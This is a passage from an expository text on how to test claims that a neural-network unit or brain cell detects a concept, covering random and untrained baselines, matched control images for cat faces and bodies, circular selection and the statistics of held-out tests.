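Many researchers now look for better directions than single units or random ones. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer. Because there may be tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model write a label for each one and then test how well the label predicts when the feature is active.

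Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether such scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of the same models. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the tables that convert between tokens (words or pieces of words) and lists of numbers. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a word had no consistent representation.

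At larger model sizes, the labels were often about as accurate for randomised models as for trained ones. Only the noise control was near chance. Training made more difference in the smallest models.

| Score | Does it separate trained from randomised models? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of automatic labels (ROC area) | Often not, especially in larger models |
| Share of variance in the activations that the autoencoder reconstructs | Often not |
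| Cosine similarity between activations and reconstruction | Often not |
| Variety of tokens that activate a feature | Yes, more clearly in later layers |

The last row suggests why the others fail. In the randomised models, a typical feature was active on one token or a handful. A label such as "the word *river*" is accurate for such a feature, but the feature reflects the input rather than anything the model has learned. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues caution that variety is only a rough measure of abstraction, since the noise control also scored high on it. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything of interest in a trained model, though it may have.

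*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the same doubt about directions. The underlying model was trained, but the researchers froze parts of the autoencoder at random values or kept them close to their random starting point. In one comparison, the restricted autoencoder reconstructed 79% of the variance, and a fully trained one reconstructed 85%. The restricted autoencoder's features scored nearly as well for interpretability.

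This seems to favour Szegedy and colleagues over *Network Dissection*, but the automatic method writes a label to fit whatever activates the feature, whereas *Network Dissection* requires a match with a concept on a fixed list. Rotation made such matches much rarer. The claim about the 2012 unit is also of the stricter kind, because the team chose cat faces first and then looked for a unit. Its accuracy score also separated the trained network from the untrained one. The results for autoencoders are a bigger problem for anyone who names a unit after looking at its top images.

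### The minimum set of comparisons

A claim that training produced a special unit for cats needs at least four comparisons.

| Comparison | How to run it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Keep the design, randomise the weights and find the best unit | The design alone produces the selectivity |
| Random directions | Mix units from the same layer of the trained network and find the best mixture | Any direction in the layer would do |
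| Best template | Compare test images with patches from the training images and find the best patch | A simple match of light and dark is enough |
| Shuffled labels | Assign the "cat" labels to test images at random and find the best unit again | The search found a lucky fit to the test images |

Each comparison must try as many candidates, with the same choice of thresholds, as the search that found the claimed unit. Otherwise the side that tried more candidates has an advantage. Suppose the index $d$ for random directions follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The best of 100 directions will have an index of about 0.38, and the best of 100,000 about 0.66. On a test with 35% cats, the larger search raises the best accuracy from 65.2% to 67.7%, even though none of the directions were learned. Retesting the winner on new images doesn't remove this advantage, because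 the best of 100,000 directions really is better than the best of 100.

The shuffled-label test is easy to run incorrectly. Baek and colleagues compared their face-selective units with shuffled responses from those same units. They had chosen those units for their high preference for faces, so the unshuffled responses were bound to be more selective. A fair test would shuffle the labels first and then search all 43,264 units again.

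Comparisons with untrained networks also need several sets of random weights, because the number of face-selective units varied so much from one network to the next. A set with the same mean and variance as the trained weights is also useful, because Heap and colleagues found that models with such weights resembled trained models more closely than models with their actual initial weights did.

Le and colleagues ran two of the four comparisons. They tested the untrained network, again taking the best unit, and 100,000 templates. Their K-means baseline had only 30,000 candidates, so it may have been at a disadvantage. They don't report a test with shuffled labels, but the cat test had 28,409 images, so a chance fit is very unlikely to explain a 10-point gain. The lack of a test with random directions matters more. A fair one would use random mixtures of top-layer units that receive input from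 the same region of the image as the cat-face unit, and would try as many mixtures as there were units in the original search. If the best mixture also reached about 75%, the network would still have learned something about cats, but there would be little reason to single out that one unit.

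## Control images that separate a concept from its look-alikes

The comparisons with untrained networks, templates and random directions all use the same test images, so a flaw in those images affects every candidate. The main flaw in the 2012 test set was its random distractors, which differ from cats and faces in many ways. A unit can gain accuracy by detecting any of these differences. One remedy is to add control images, which are distractors that share one named property with the concept. A unit that responds to that property rather than to the concept will produce false alarms on these images.

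### When positives and negatives come from different collections

In the face and cat tests, Le and colleagues took the positives and the distractors from different collections, so a unit could separate them by framing, sharpness, contrast or colour without responding to faces or cats. A unit that detected any property found in 65% of the cat photographs and 20% of the distractors would match the cat unit's accuracy. One such property might be a large object in the middle of the image with a blurred background, since people often photograph their pets from close up.

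Very crude differences between the cat pictures and the distractors probably can't explain the scores. If the cat pictures had been brighter or browner, some template or untrained unit would probably have detected this, yet the best of them reached only 67.8%. Framing and background blur are harder to rule out, because a network trained on millions of video frames may well have learned to respond to them. The team also whitened the images, which usually boosts fine detail, so a difference in sharpness might affect the network more than a human viewer.

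It is best to take the pictures with and without cats from one source, such as the same Flickr accounts. A simple way to check an existing test is to cover the middle of every picture with a grey square and score the unit again. If the unit still separates the two groups, the edges of the pictures contain a clue, although the clue could be parts of the cat that the square doesn't cover.

The body test is better matched, because its positive and negative images come from the same street recordings. But each positive is a crop around a pedestrian, while the negatives are arbitrary pieces of street, so a unit that responds to a single tall shape in the middle of the image could score well. The backgrounds may differ too, since pedestrians tend to be on pavements and crossings.

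### How neuroscientists choose controls for face cells

Neuroscientists have long had the same problem with face cells, neurons that respond more to faces than to other things. Many of these cells form clusters, called face patches, in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used a typical set of controls to find face cells in macaque monkeys, screening cells with 16 images each of faces, bodies, hands, gadgets, fruits and scrambled patterns.

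Each category tests a different alternative explanation for a cell's response to faces. Fruits are round and smooth like a head, and hands have skin. Gadgets have small, high-contrast parts. Bodies usually appear together with faces, so a cell might respond to either. Scrambled patterns have small-scale texture but no recognisable arrangement.

The thresholds for selectivity are modest. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* describes a screening with 16 faces and 80 other objects, in which 90% of cells had a selectivity index above 0.33. That index has the same formula as mean selectivity, so 0.33 means that the response to faces was about twice the response to other objects. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* also uses a twofold difference. The researchers tested each cell with greyscale images from 14 categories,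 but they defined face cells by comparing responses to faces with responses to only bodies and fruits.

Shi and colleagues required an index $d$ of at least 0.2, using the same formula as Baek and colleagues. If the responses are normally distributed, this corresponds to an ROC area of only 0.56. The 2012 cat-face unit had an index of about 1.2, well above this threshold, but it was tested against different distractors.

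Broad categories also leave out the closest look-alikes. In *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces*, Bardon explains the problem with a hypothetical "tennis neuron". If it responds to tennis balls, a lemon is a better test than a chair because it has a similar colour and a fairly similar shape but is unrelated to tennis. This makes the lemon a near-miss control. A tennis racket is also a useful test because it belongs to the tennis category but looks nothing like the ball.

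### A search through millions of images

Even a careful control set contains only the images that experimenters thought to include. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, searched for counterexamples on a much larger scale. They studied three human brain regions that seem selective for faces, bodies and places. By their criterion, a claim of selectivity fails if any of the images that produce a region's highest responses show something other than the claimed category.

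Nobody can look at millions of pictures in a brain scanner, so the team built a model of each region and searched with the model:

1. They scanned four people for about 10 hours each, showing them 185 photographs at least 20 times apiece.
2. They ran the photographs through ResNet-50, a network trained to classify images, and found the weighted sum of its features that best matched each region's average response.
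3. They tested the models on photographs and people left out of the fitting. The predicted and measured responses had an average correlation of 0.82. Professors who had published extensively on these parts of the brain achieved 0.77 when they guessed the responses.
4. They ran 3,450,194 images through the models and inspected those with the highest predicted responses.

All of the top 5,000 images for each region clearly belonged to the expected category, as did 200 more sampled from the top 100,000. One of the three image collections contained only faces, which made the face result easier to obtain. When the team removed it, the top 5,000 images still all contained faces. A similar test for places also found no exceptions, but the team did not test bodies this way. They also used an image generator to synthesise pictures with even higher predicted responses, and these were also recognisable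 members of the expected categories.

The same method gave the opposite result for units in AlexNet. Ratan Murty and colleagues picked units in the network's last convolutional layer that responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes and objects. They modelled the units' average response in the same way and repeated the search, and 85% of the top images were not faces. The units had passed a control set much like those used for face cells, so passing a test against a few broad categories is weak evidence of selectivity.

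The result for the brain is impressive, but the search used predicted responses, so it will miss a non-face image that strongly activates the face region if the models predict too weak a response. The team also expects the models to do poorly on line drawings. Even with no exceptions among 200 images, up to about 1.5% of the top 100,000, or 1,500 images, could be exceptions (with 95% confidence). The top 100,000 are only 3% of the collection, so the search tested the strongest predicted responses rather than how well the regions would work as detectors.

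The same search is easier and more conclusive for a unit in an artificial network, because one can run all 3.45 million images through the network and measure the unit's activations instead of predicting them with a model. Any non-cat image that ranks near the top is then an actual counterexample.

### Faces or features that faces happen to have

Vinken and colleagues argued in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* (2023) that a cell can prefer faces without any machinery specific to faces. They found that a cell's tuning to features of ordinary objects predicts how strongly it prefers faces. If the same rule accounts for a cell's responses to clocks, bags and faces, faces may just be the objects that best fit the rule.

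Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) extended the argument in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, using an unusually good set of look-alikes. They recorded from eight macaques looking at 100 photographs of objects in which people see an illusory face and 100 of the same kinds of objects without one. Because each pair matched in object type, a stronger response to the illusory faces couldn't be explained by a preference for one type of object, such as handbags.

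The face cells preferred the illusory faces to matched objects, but apparently not because the illusory faces looked like faces. People's ratings of how easily they could see a face in each picture explained at most about 2% of the variation in an average cell's responses. The researchers then cut the pictures into quadrants and either shuffled the quadrants or showed them one at a time. The table shows what share of the original preference remained.

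| Change to the pictures | Face cells, central region | Face cells, anterior region | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrants shuffled | 37% | 57% | 15% |
| Only the quadrants with the "eyes" | 75% | 78% | 16% |

People's perception of the illusion depended on the arrangement of the parts, but the cells kept most of their preference when they received only the "eye" parts, which on their own are just holes, knobs or other round details. A model fitted only to the cells' responses to objects without real or illusory faces also predicted which cells would prefer the illusory faces (correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 in the two regions).

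Scrambling an image can lower a cell's response whatever the image shows, so comparing intact faces with scrambled faces isn't enough to show that the cell is selective for faces. Sharma and colleagues compared scrambled illusory faces with scrambled matched objects. Cutting up an image to scramble it also creates new edges, so in a follow-up they drew a grey cross over the intact pictures to give them lines similar to those in the scrambled ones.

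Recordings from people fit this account less well. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* reports results from electrodes in the brains of 44 patients. At 753 recording sites, responses to human faces differed from responses to other objects, but only 162 of those sites (21.5%) were also selective for face-like objects. A weak effect at the other sites may have gone undetected, but the results suggest that vaguely face-like features aren't enough to produce a selective response at most of them.

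Context can also produce a response. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face cells in two macaques responded to the part of a photograph where a face would normally be, such as the area above a body, even if something else was there. A control set that shows every object alone on a blank background would not reveal this effect.

### Selectivity without examples of the category

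Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity and functional specialization*, tested the general-feature account with artificial networks. They trained the networks from random weights to predict human brain responses to photographs, without category labels. By the pixel-overlap rule from *Network Dissection*, units in the face-region network became head detectors, and units in the body-region network became person detectors. Khosla and Wehbe then trained new networks without any images that contained the region's preferred category, and the selectivity mostly remained.

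This experiment answers a different question from the 2012 one, in which Le and colleagues retrained their network without the frames that contained faces. The newer networks learned to imitate brains that had been looking at faces for decades. Khosla and Wehbe show that a region's responses to other things contain enough information to reconstruct its preference for faces. They don't show that a network trained only on images would develop a face unit without seeing faces. The 2012 experiment is more relevant to that question, and the best unit's accuracy fell sharply in it.

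Still, both results make it more plausible that the 2012 cat-face unit responds to a general pattern that cats share with other things.

### A switch after 100 milliseconds

Shi and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the general and the face-specific accounts. They showed macaques 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects, for 150 milliseconds each, and described each image by 60 numbers computed from AlexNet's activations. They modelled a cell's response as a weighted sum of these numbers, $r=\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f}$, where $\mathbf{f}$ contains the image's 60 numbers and $\mathbf{c}$ contains the cell's weights. For each cell, they estimated one set of weights from its responses to objects and another from its responses to faces. If the cell encodes faces in the same way as other objects, the two sets should agree.

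From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the weights for faces and objects were positively correlated. The face weights then changed within 20 milliseconds, while the object weights stayed much the same. In 62% of cells in one face patch and 57% in another, the tuning to faces clearly reversed along the two main dimensions. The later responses were better for telling one face from another. The researchers conclude that the cells first use a general code to detect a face and then switch to a face-specific code to identify it.

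The controls show why response strength can mislead. The 100 most effective pictures without a face produced, on average, 1.29 times the response of the 100 least effective faces. Animal bodies with the heads greyed out were particularly effective. Yet of these two sets, only the faces triggered the switch. In single images, the switch was robust for human and monkey faces, variable for dog faces and weaker for illusory faces.

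Outside researchers interviewed in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) mostly welcomed the finding. Shahab Bakhtiari of the Université de Montréal suggested that the two theories had been describing the same cells at different moments. Johannes Fahrenfort of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam said the switch could reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience rather than a move from detection to identification.

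The 2012 network processes each image in a single pass and gives one activation per unit, so at best its cat-face unit resembles a face cell in the first 100 milliseconds. Near-miss controls are therefore more important for the unit than for the cell, because the unit has no later response phase that could separate cats from look-alikes that also activate it.

### Illusory faces and models that answer in words

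Matched controls can also reveal that two models with similar scores behave quite differently. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, gave six vision models pictures of objects with illusory faces and had them choose between human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. The main comparison used 400 illusory faces that people had judged to be non-human. Each had three controls from the same photograph:

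- a piece of background away from any illusory face
- the face region cut into an 8-by-8 grid of tiles and shuffled
- a plain patch of the region's average colour

The table shows how often each model chose "human", in per cent, when the categories were described as kinds of face ("a human face", "an animal face" and so on).

| Model | Illusory face | Background | Scrambled | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
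| LLaVA-1.5 | 59 | 12 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51 | 52 | 59 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 19 | 28 | 86 | 31 |
| CLIP, larger version | 44 | 50 | 87 | 87 |
| ViT | 5 | 9 | 8 | 0.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL both labeled every photograph of a real face and about half of the illusory faces "human", so only the control images showed a difference between the models. LLaVA-1.5 chose "human" less often when the face-like arrangement was absent and never for a plain patch, but Qwen2-VL chose it for every plain patch. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of these patches, it described a person in all of them. It still answered "human" when they gave it no image, so the answer came from the wording of the question.

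Different wording changed the results for other models too. When the question included a note that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, and widened the "human" category to include such patterns, LLaVA-1.5 labeled nearly everything human, including all the plain patches. CLIP picks the description that best matches an image. With four descriptions per category, both versions of CLIP chose "human" more often for illusory faces than for any control.

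This experiment tests the models' answers, which are choices between verbal categories, but its controls can also be used to test units. A plain patch shows the unit's activation when there is nothing to detect. With a threshold below that value, a blank picture would count as a cat. The 2012 face unit's activations tended to be above 0 for faces and below 0 for distractors, so a blank picture should also score below 0.

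### A control set for cat faces

The set below starts with ordinary photographs of cats facing the camera. All the photographs should come from the same sources and have the same range of sizes, sharpness and file compression. A head in a control image should fill about as much of the picture as a cat's head does.

| Images | Rival explanation | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs facing the camera | The unit responds to any furry animal face | Include dogs with pointed and with floppy ears |
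| Foxes facing the camera | It responds to pointed ears on a narrow face | Match coat colours to those of the cats where possible |
| Human faces | It responds to any face, or to two dark spots above a third | Include different skin tones, ages and hairstyles |
| Cats from behind | It responds to fur, ears or the outline of a cat | Leave the ears visible in half of the pictures |
| Cats with their faces masked | It responds to the body or the surroundings | Make a second copy with an equal mask over the body |
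| Scrambled cat faces | It responds to eyes, whiskers and fur in any arrangement | Scramble dog faces in the same way for comparison |
| The same rooms without the cats | It responds to sofas, indoor light or the camera | Keep the camera in the same place |
| Drawings of cat faces | It depends on the texture of real fur | Include drawings of dogs and household objects |

A unit for cat faces should respond weakly to everything in the first seven rows. The drawings are different because they do show cat faces. If the unit responds to them but not to drawings of dogs, that is good evidence that the layout of the face matters. If it doesn't respond to the cat drawings, it may still be a detector for photographed cat faces, and the claim should cover only photographs.

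The rows are more useful together than separately. A unit for fur would respond to dogs, cats from behind, masked cats and scrambled faces, but not to human faces. A unit for two dark spots on a pale oval would respond to human faces, some dogs and probably drawings, but much less to cats from behind. A unit for the settings where people film their pets would respond to the empty rooms.

Each picture with the face masked needs a second copy with an equal area of the body masked, because any mask adds sharp edges and hides part of the picture. If covering the face lowers the activation much more than covering the body, the unit depends on the face. Ratan Murty and colleagues tested their brain models more thoroughly, covering each image with 2,000 different masks and combining the predicted responses into a map of which parts mattered. Hands and torsos drove the model of the body region, and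 faces did not.

Testers should decide what counts as a cat before they see the activations, because deciding afterward would let them treat almost any result as support for the claim. Images of lynxes and lions are the hardest negative controls available if the claim is about house cats, but they are positive examples if it is about the whole cat family.

### A control set for human bodies

The body set should include photographs from homes, beaches and offices as well as streets. The 2012 test images were black and white, so it makes sense to run every picture both in colour and in greyscale.

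| Images | Rival explanation | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, tree trunks and floor lamps | The unit responds to any tall, narrow shape | Match height and width to those of standing people |
| Mannequins | It responds to a human outline, whether or not a person is there | Include mannequins with and without clothes |
| Hanging clothes | It responds to fabric, folds or the outline of a coat | Use the same kinds of clothes that the people wear |
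| Isolated faces | It responds to heads or faces | Crop at the neck |
| Upright animals, such as standing bears and penguins | It responds to any upright body with a head on top | Match their size and position to those of the people |
| Seated people | It responds only to people who are standing | Include people seen from the side and behind tables |
| The same places without people | It responds to pavements, doorways or the camera | Keep the camera in the same place |

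A human-body detector should respond to seated people. If a unit responds to standing people and posts but not to seated people, "upright shape" is a better label. Turning the same photographs on their side is another test, because it changes the body's orientation but not the clothes, skin or outline. A weaker response to a sideways person doesn't prove that the unit ignores bodies, however, since people lying down may have been rare in the training frames.

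Mannequins are the hardest case to interpret. They have nearly all the visible properties of a person, and in some photographs even people can't tell the two apart. A strong response to mannequins is compatible with a unit that detects human-shaped bodies, but not with one that responds only to living people. Le and colleagues claimed to have found a detector for "human bodies", so a response to mannequins would weaken that claim much less than a response to lamp posts or coats.

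### Scoring each kind of control separately

The researcher should set the threshold on other images, such as a separate group of cats and random photographs, then apply it unchanged to every row and report the share of that row's images above it. Combining the rows with random distractors would hide the most important failures. Suppose a cat-face unit has a false-alarm rate of 10% on 10,000 random photographs, and 90 of 200 dogs also exceed its threshold. The combined false-alarm rate is only 10.7%, but the rate for dogs alone is 45%, close to the hit rate one would expect of such a unit for cats.

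Each edited picture or empty room has its own original, so the two are best compared as a pair. Chen and colleagues did this by subtracting the rate of "human" answers on each control from the rate on the matching illusory faces. If 50% of intact cat pictures and 12% of the same pictures with masked faces lie above the threshold, the face accounts for at most 38 percentage points minus the drop that an equal mask over the body produces. Comparing the raw activations is also useful, because a mask can lower the unit's activation on nearly every picture without pushing many of them below the threshold.

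These control sets can be expanded, and one used to test self-supervised networks has 40 conditions. New conditions are most useful when they are based on images that activate the unit but don't show the concept. If a search through millions of photographs finds several owls among the unit's top images, owls can be added as a condition, and new owl pictures can test whether the unit responds to owls in general.

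## Held-out tests and how many images they need

Even carefully matched control images give a misleading score if the researcher also used them to pick the unit. The unit that scores best on a set of images is usually good, but its score is also partly due to chance, which doesn't carry over to new images. Choosing a unit, its label or its threshold on the same images used to score it is called circular selection.

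### How selection can create an effect

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this "double dipping" and show how much it can distort results. They used brain scans of people who judged either whether a pictured object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Within one brain region, they kept only the voxels (small cubes of scanned tissue) that responded differently to any two conditions. They then divided the scans into halves, learned the typical pattern for each condition from one half, and used those patterns to decode the conditions in the other half. Accuracy was above 90% for both the kind of object and the task, where chance was 50%.

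The team had chosen the voxels using both halves, so the test half was not truly held out. When they ran the same analysis on random numbers, they got equivalent results. When they chose the voxels without the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, the task could no longer be decoded, which means the earlier result had come from the circular selection. The selection had also inflated accuracy for the kind of object, which fell to about 75%.

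The team also showed a subtler distortion in a simulation. They made a region equally active in conditions A and B, then selected voxels by comparing A with a third condition in which the region was inactive. The selected voxels seemed to respond significantly more to A than to B in 20 of 100 runs, when a correct test would give about 5. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five prominent journals published in 2008, although they don't think all of these papers' main claims are wrong.

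They recommend either using new data for the final analysis or selecting by a criterion statistically independent of the result. The second option doesn't work when accuracy is both the selection criterion and the result, as it was in the 2012 test.

### How much luck could have added in 2012

The size of the problem depends on how many candidates the team compared and how many images they used. With $A$ for accuracy and $n$ for the number of images, the standard error for the cat-face unit is

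$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.748\times0.252}{28{,}409}}\approx0.0026$$

or 0.26 percentage points. Suppose the search covered a million units at 20 thresholds each, which makes 20 million candidates. (Eight maps per stage, each with at most 200 by 200 positions, give at most 960,000 final outputs over the three stages, so a million is generous.) Suppose also that all the candidates have the same true accuracy, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. The best of 20 million draws from a bell curve is typically about 5.4 standard deviations above the average, so luck would add about 1.4 points.

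These assumptions probably make the estimate too high. Neighbouring thresholds on one unit give nearly identical results, and nearby units receive overlapping parts of the image. Most units also score so far below the best one that a chance gain of a point or two would not put them first.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a bound that doesn't require the candidates to be independent. They derive it for one unit compared with many concepts, but the same argument works for many units compared with one concept. With 95% confidence, the measured accuracy of each of $k$ candidates is within

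$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. For 20 million candidates and 28,409 images, this is 1.9 points. The cat-face unit's true accuracy on images of this kind is therefore very likely to be at least 72.9%, still 8 points above always answering "no". The bound does assume that the images are independent random draws and that the thresholds were fixed in advance. The second assumption is only roughly true, because the team spaced the thresholds between each unit's lowest and highest activations on the test images.

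Luck is even less likely to make a worthless unit look like a detector. Suppose a unit's activation is unrelated to what the images show, and its threshold is lowered one image at a time. Each cat that passes adds one correct answer compared with always answering "no", and each other image removes one. Since other images outnumber cats, the running total tends to fall. The chance that it ever reaches $g$ is about $(10{,}000/18{,}409)^g$, or $0.543^g$, so the best of a million such units would gain only about 23 correct answers. The cat-face unit gained about 2,840. The best unit in the untrained network gained about 340, so its weak preference for cats was real too.

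Luck matters much more in a small test. With 100 cats and 184 other images, the best of a million worthless units would still classify about 18 more images correctly than labeling every image "not a cat" would. That 6-point gain would bring its accuracy to 71%, higher than K-means achieved in the 2012 cat test.

The body test may contain several shifted and mirrored copies of each pedestrian. If all copies of a pedestrian always got the same answer, the 13,026 positives would provide only as much information as about 3,900 separate people, and the random error in the hit rate would nearly double. When such a dataset is divided into discovery and test images, all copies of a pedestrian should go in the same set. Otherwise, some people in the test images will also have been used to select the unit.

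### Why the new images should come from a new source

A fresh draw of Flickr cats and ImageNet distractors would therefore probably lower the cat-face unit's accuracy by at most a point or two. The new images would also carry over every difference between the two collections, so if the unit gained accuracy by responding to blurred backgrounds, it would do so again.

In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) review several cases in which networks relied on incidental clues. One model recognised horses by a watermark from the source of the photographs. Networks trained on chest X-rays could identify the hospital that produced an image almost perfectly, and this affected their pneumonia predictions because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. Holding out images at random would not have exposed either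 problem, since the held-out images would contain the same clues.

To test the cat-face unit on a new source, a researcher could use photographs from animal shelters or stills from home security cameras, with cats and distractors from the same source. The researcher should first apply the old threshold unchanged, then calculate the ROC area. If the hit rate falls but the ROC area doesn't, the unit still separates cats from distractors and only the threshold is wrong for the new images, perhaps because they are darker. If the ROC area falls too, some of the unit's apparent selectivity depended on the original collections.

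More pictures from one source can't make up for a lack of other sources. Ten thousand photographs from one shelter would measure the unit's performance on that shelter's photographs very precisely, but a thousand from each of four sources would be better evidence about cats in general.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that none of $n$ distractors passes a unit's threshold. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance of this result is $(1-f)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest false-alarm rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

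$$f=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The approximation is slightly too high for very small tests (the exact limit for 20 distractors is 14%). The last column below shows the unit's precision if its false-alarm rate is at that limit, its hit rate is 50% and one image in 1,000 shows a cat.

| Distractors, none above the threshold | 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate | Precision at that limit |
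|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 50% |
| 18,409 | 0.016% | 75% |

A unit can therefore produce no false alarms on a page of 20 distractors and still be useless for finding cats in a large collection. To be confident that at least half of the images it flags show cats, one would need to test it on about 6,000 distractors and see no false alarms.

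The limits are looser if the researcher chose the unit because it had no false alarms on those images. For the best of $k$ candidates, the 3 becomes $\ln(20k)$, which is about 17 for a million units, so a test with only 20 distractors would rule out almost nothing.

Measuring a hit rate takes fewer images. With 100 cats, a measured hit rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and with about 1,070 cats the margin is 3 points. With a control group of, for example, 200 dogs, the margin is about 7 points, which is small enough to show that a false-alarm rate of 45% on dogs is far above a rate of 10% on random photographs.

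These limits apply only to images like those in the test. The 18,409 ImageNet distractors came from a collection with nearly 22,000 categories. If the categories were of equal size, about four in ten would have contributed no image. A unit could therefore respond to every picture in several of these missing categories without making an error in the test.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

One small test using recordings from human brains gave an almost perfect result. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from 993 units in eight patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. A unit here is either a single neuron or a few neurons whose signals the researchers could not separate.

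The team used separate sessions for selection and testing. In a screening session, they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, and noted which ones produced a response. In a later session, they showed three to eight different views of each person or thing that had produced a response, mixed with other pictures. Nearly all the published results come from the later sessions.

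One unit responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures, giving an ROC area of 1.00. Another responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, which is good evidence that the response didn't depend on a visual feature the pictures shared.

By the rule above, the first unit could still respond to almost 4% of other things. The true upper limit is higher because many of the 80 pictures showed the same few people and objects, so they don't count as 80 independent tests. Quian Quiroga and colleagues acknowledge that they explored only a "tiny portion of stimulus space". They also argue that finding an effective picture so quickly suggests that each cell responds to more than one thing. A rough calculation supports this. If each unit responded to just one of 10,000 things that a patient could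 recognise, about 9 of the 993 units would have responded to at least one of 94 pictures. In fact, 132 did, although the choice of familiar subjects may explain part of the difference.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many things such a neuron responds to. They treated each response as a yes or no and started by assuming that every response rate $a$ from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After $r$ responses to $S$ pictures, the probability density for $a$ becomes

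$$(S+1)\binom{S}{r}a^r(1-a)^{S-r}$$

With no responses, this gives an upper limit of about $3/S$, as before. The team extended the method to units recorded together and applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions. With a strict definition of a response, the estimated response rate averaged 0.54%, and they concluded that the rate most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 different things, a neuron with a rate of 0.54% responds to about 50 to 150 of them.

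The estimate assumes that all the neurons share one response rate, which doesn't fit the data very well. At 0.54%, a typical session should have had about 16 responsive units, but the average was 8. The responses seem to be concentrated in fewer units, so a unit that responds at all may respond to more things than the estimate suggests. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, the estimate rose to 0.9%, or 90 to 270 things. But they chose subjects that the patients knew, which may have produced more responses than less familiar ones. They also note that the neurons might signal familiarity or recent exposure rather than identity, in which case each might respond to only a few of the things the patient's memory was tracking at the time.

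### Testing labels with pictures from the web

Some methods for labelling units now include a test on new images. One of them, concept induction, searches for a logical description that fits the images that activate a unit strongly but not those that activate it weakly. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) applied it to 64 units in a network trained with labels to recognise ten kinds of scene. They searched Google Images for each unit's label and collected up to 100 pictures per label. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures in a first batch activated the unit. They kept a fifth of the pictures for a separate statistical test.

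Getting new pictures from the web is a good idea, but the rule for confirming a label is too lenient. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), which used the same method, confirms a neuron's label "regardless of how much or how often it activates for non-target images". *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) explains that these are the images retrieved for other labels.

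One of the units that Sen Sarma and colleagues labelled "snowy mountain" was active for 95% of the pictures of snowy mountains and 53% of the other pictures, yet its label counts as confirmed. If one picture in 100 showed a snowy mountain, fewer than 2% of the pictures that activated the unit would show one.

The unit is a better detector than this suggests. Its median activation was 5.99 for snowy mountains and 0.23 for other pictures, so many of the false alarms were very weak. The published test statistic implies an ROC area of about 0.9. A higher threshold would probably remove most of the false alarms while still detecting many of the mountains, but it would have to be tested on new pictures.

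The results also show how selection inflates scores. Of the 32 units with confirmed labels, five scored below 80% on the reserved pictures. All five had scored between 80% and 85% in the first batch, close to the cut-off, where luck is most likely to affect which units pass. But with only about 20 reserved pictures per label, the standard error is about 9 points, so the second test can't show whether those five labels are really worse than the rest.

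The statistical test checked whether activations tended to be higher for the target pictures, and 29 of the 32 units passed. One unit labelled "city" passed even though it was active for 80% of city pictures and 71% of other pictures.

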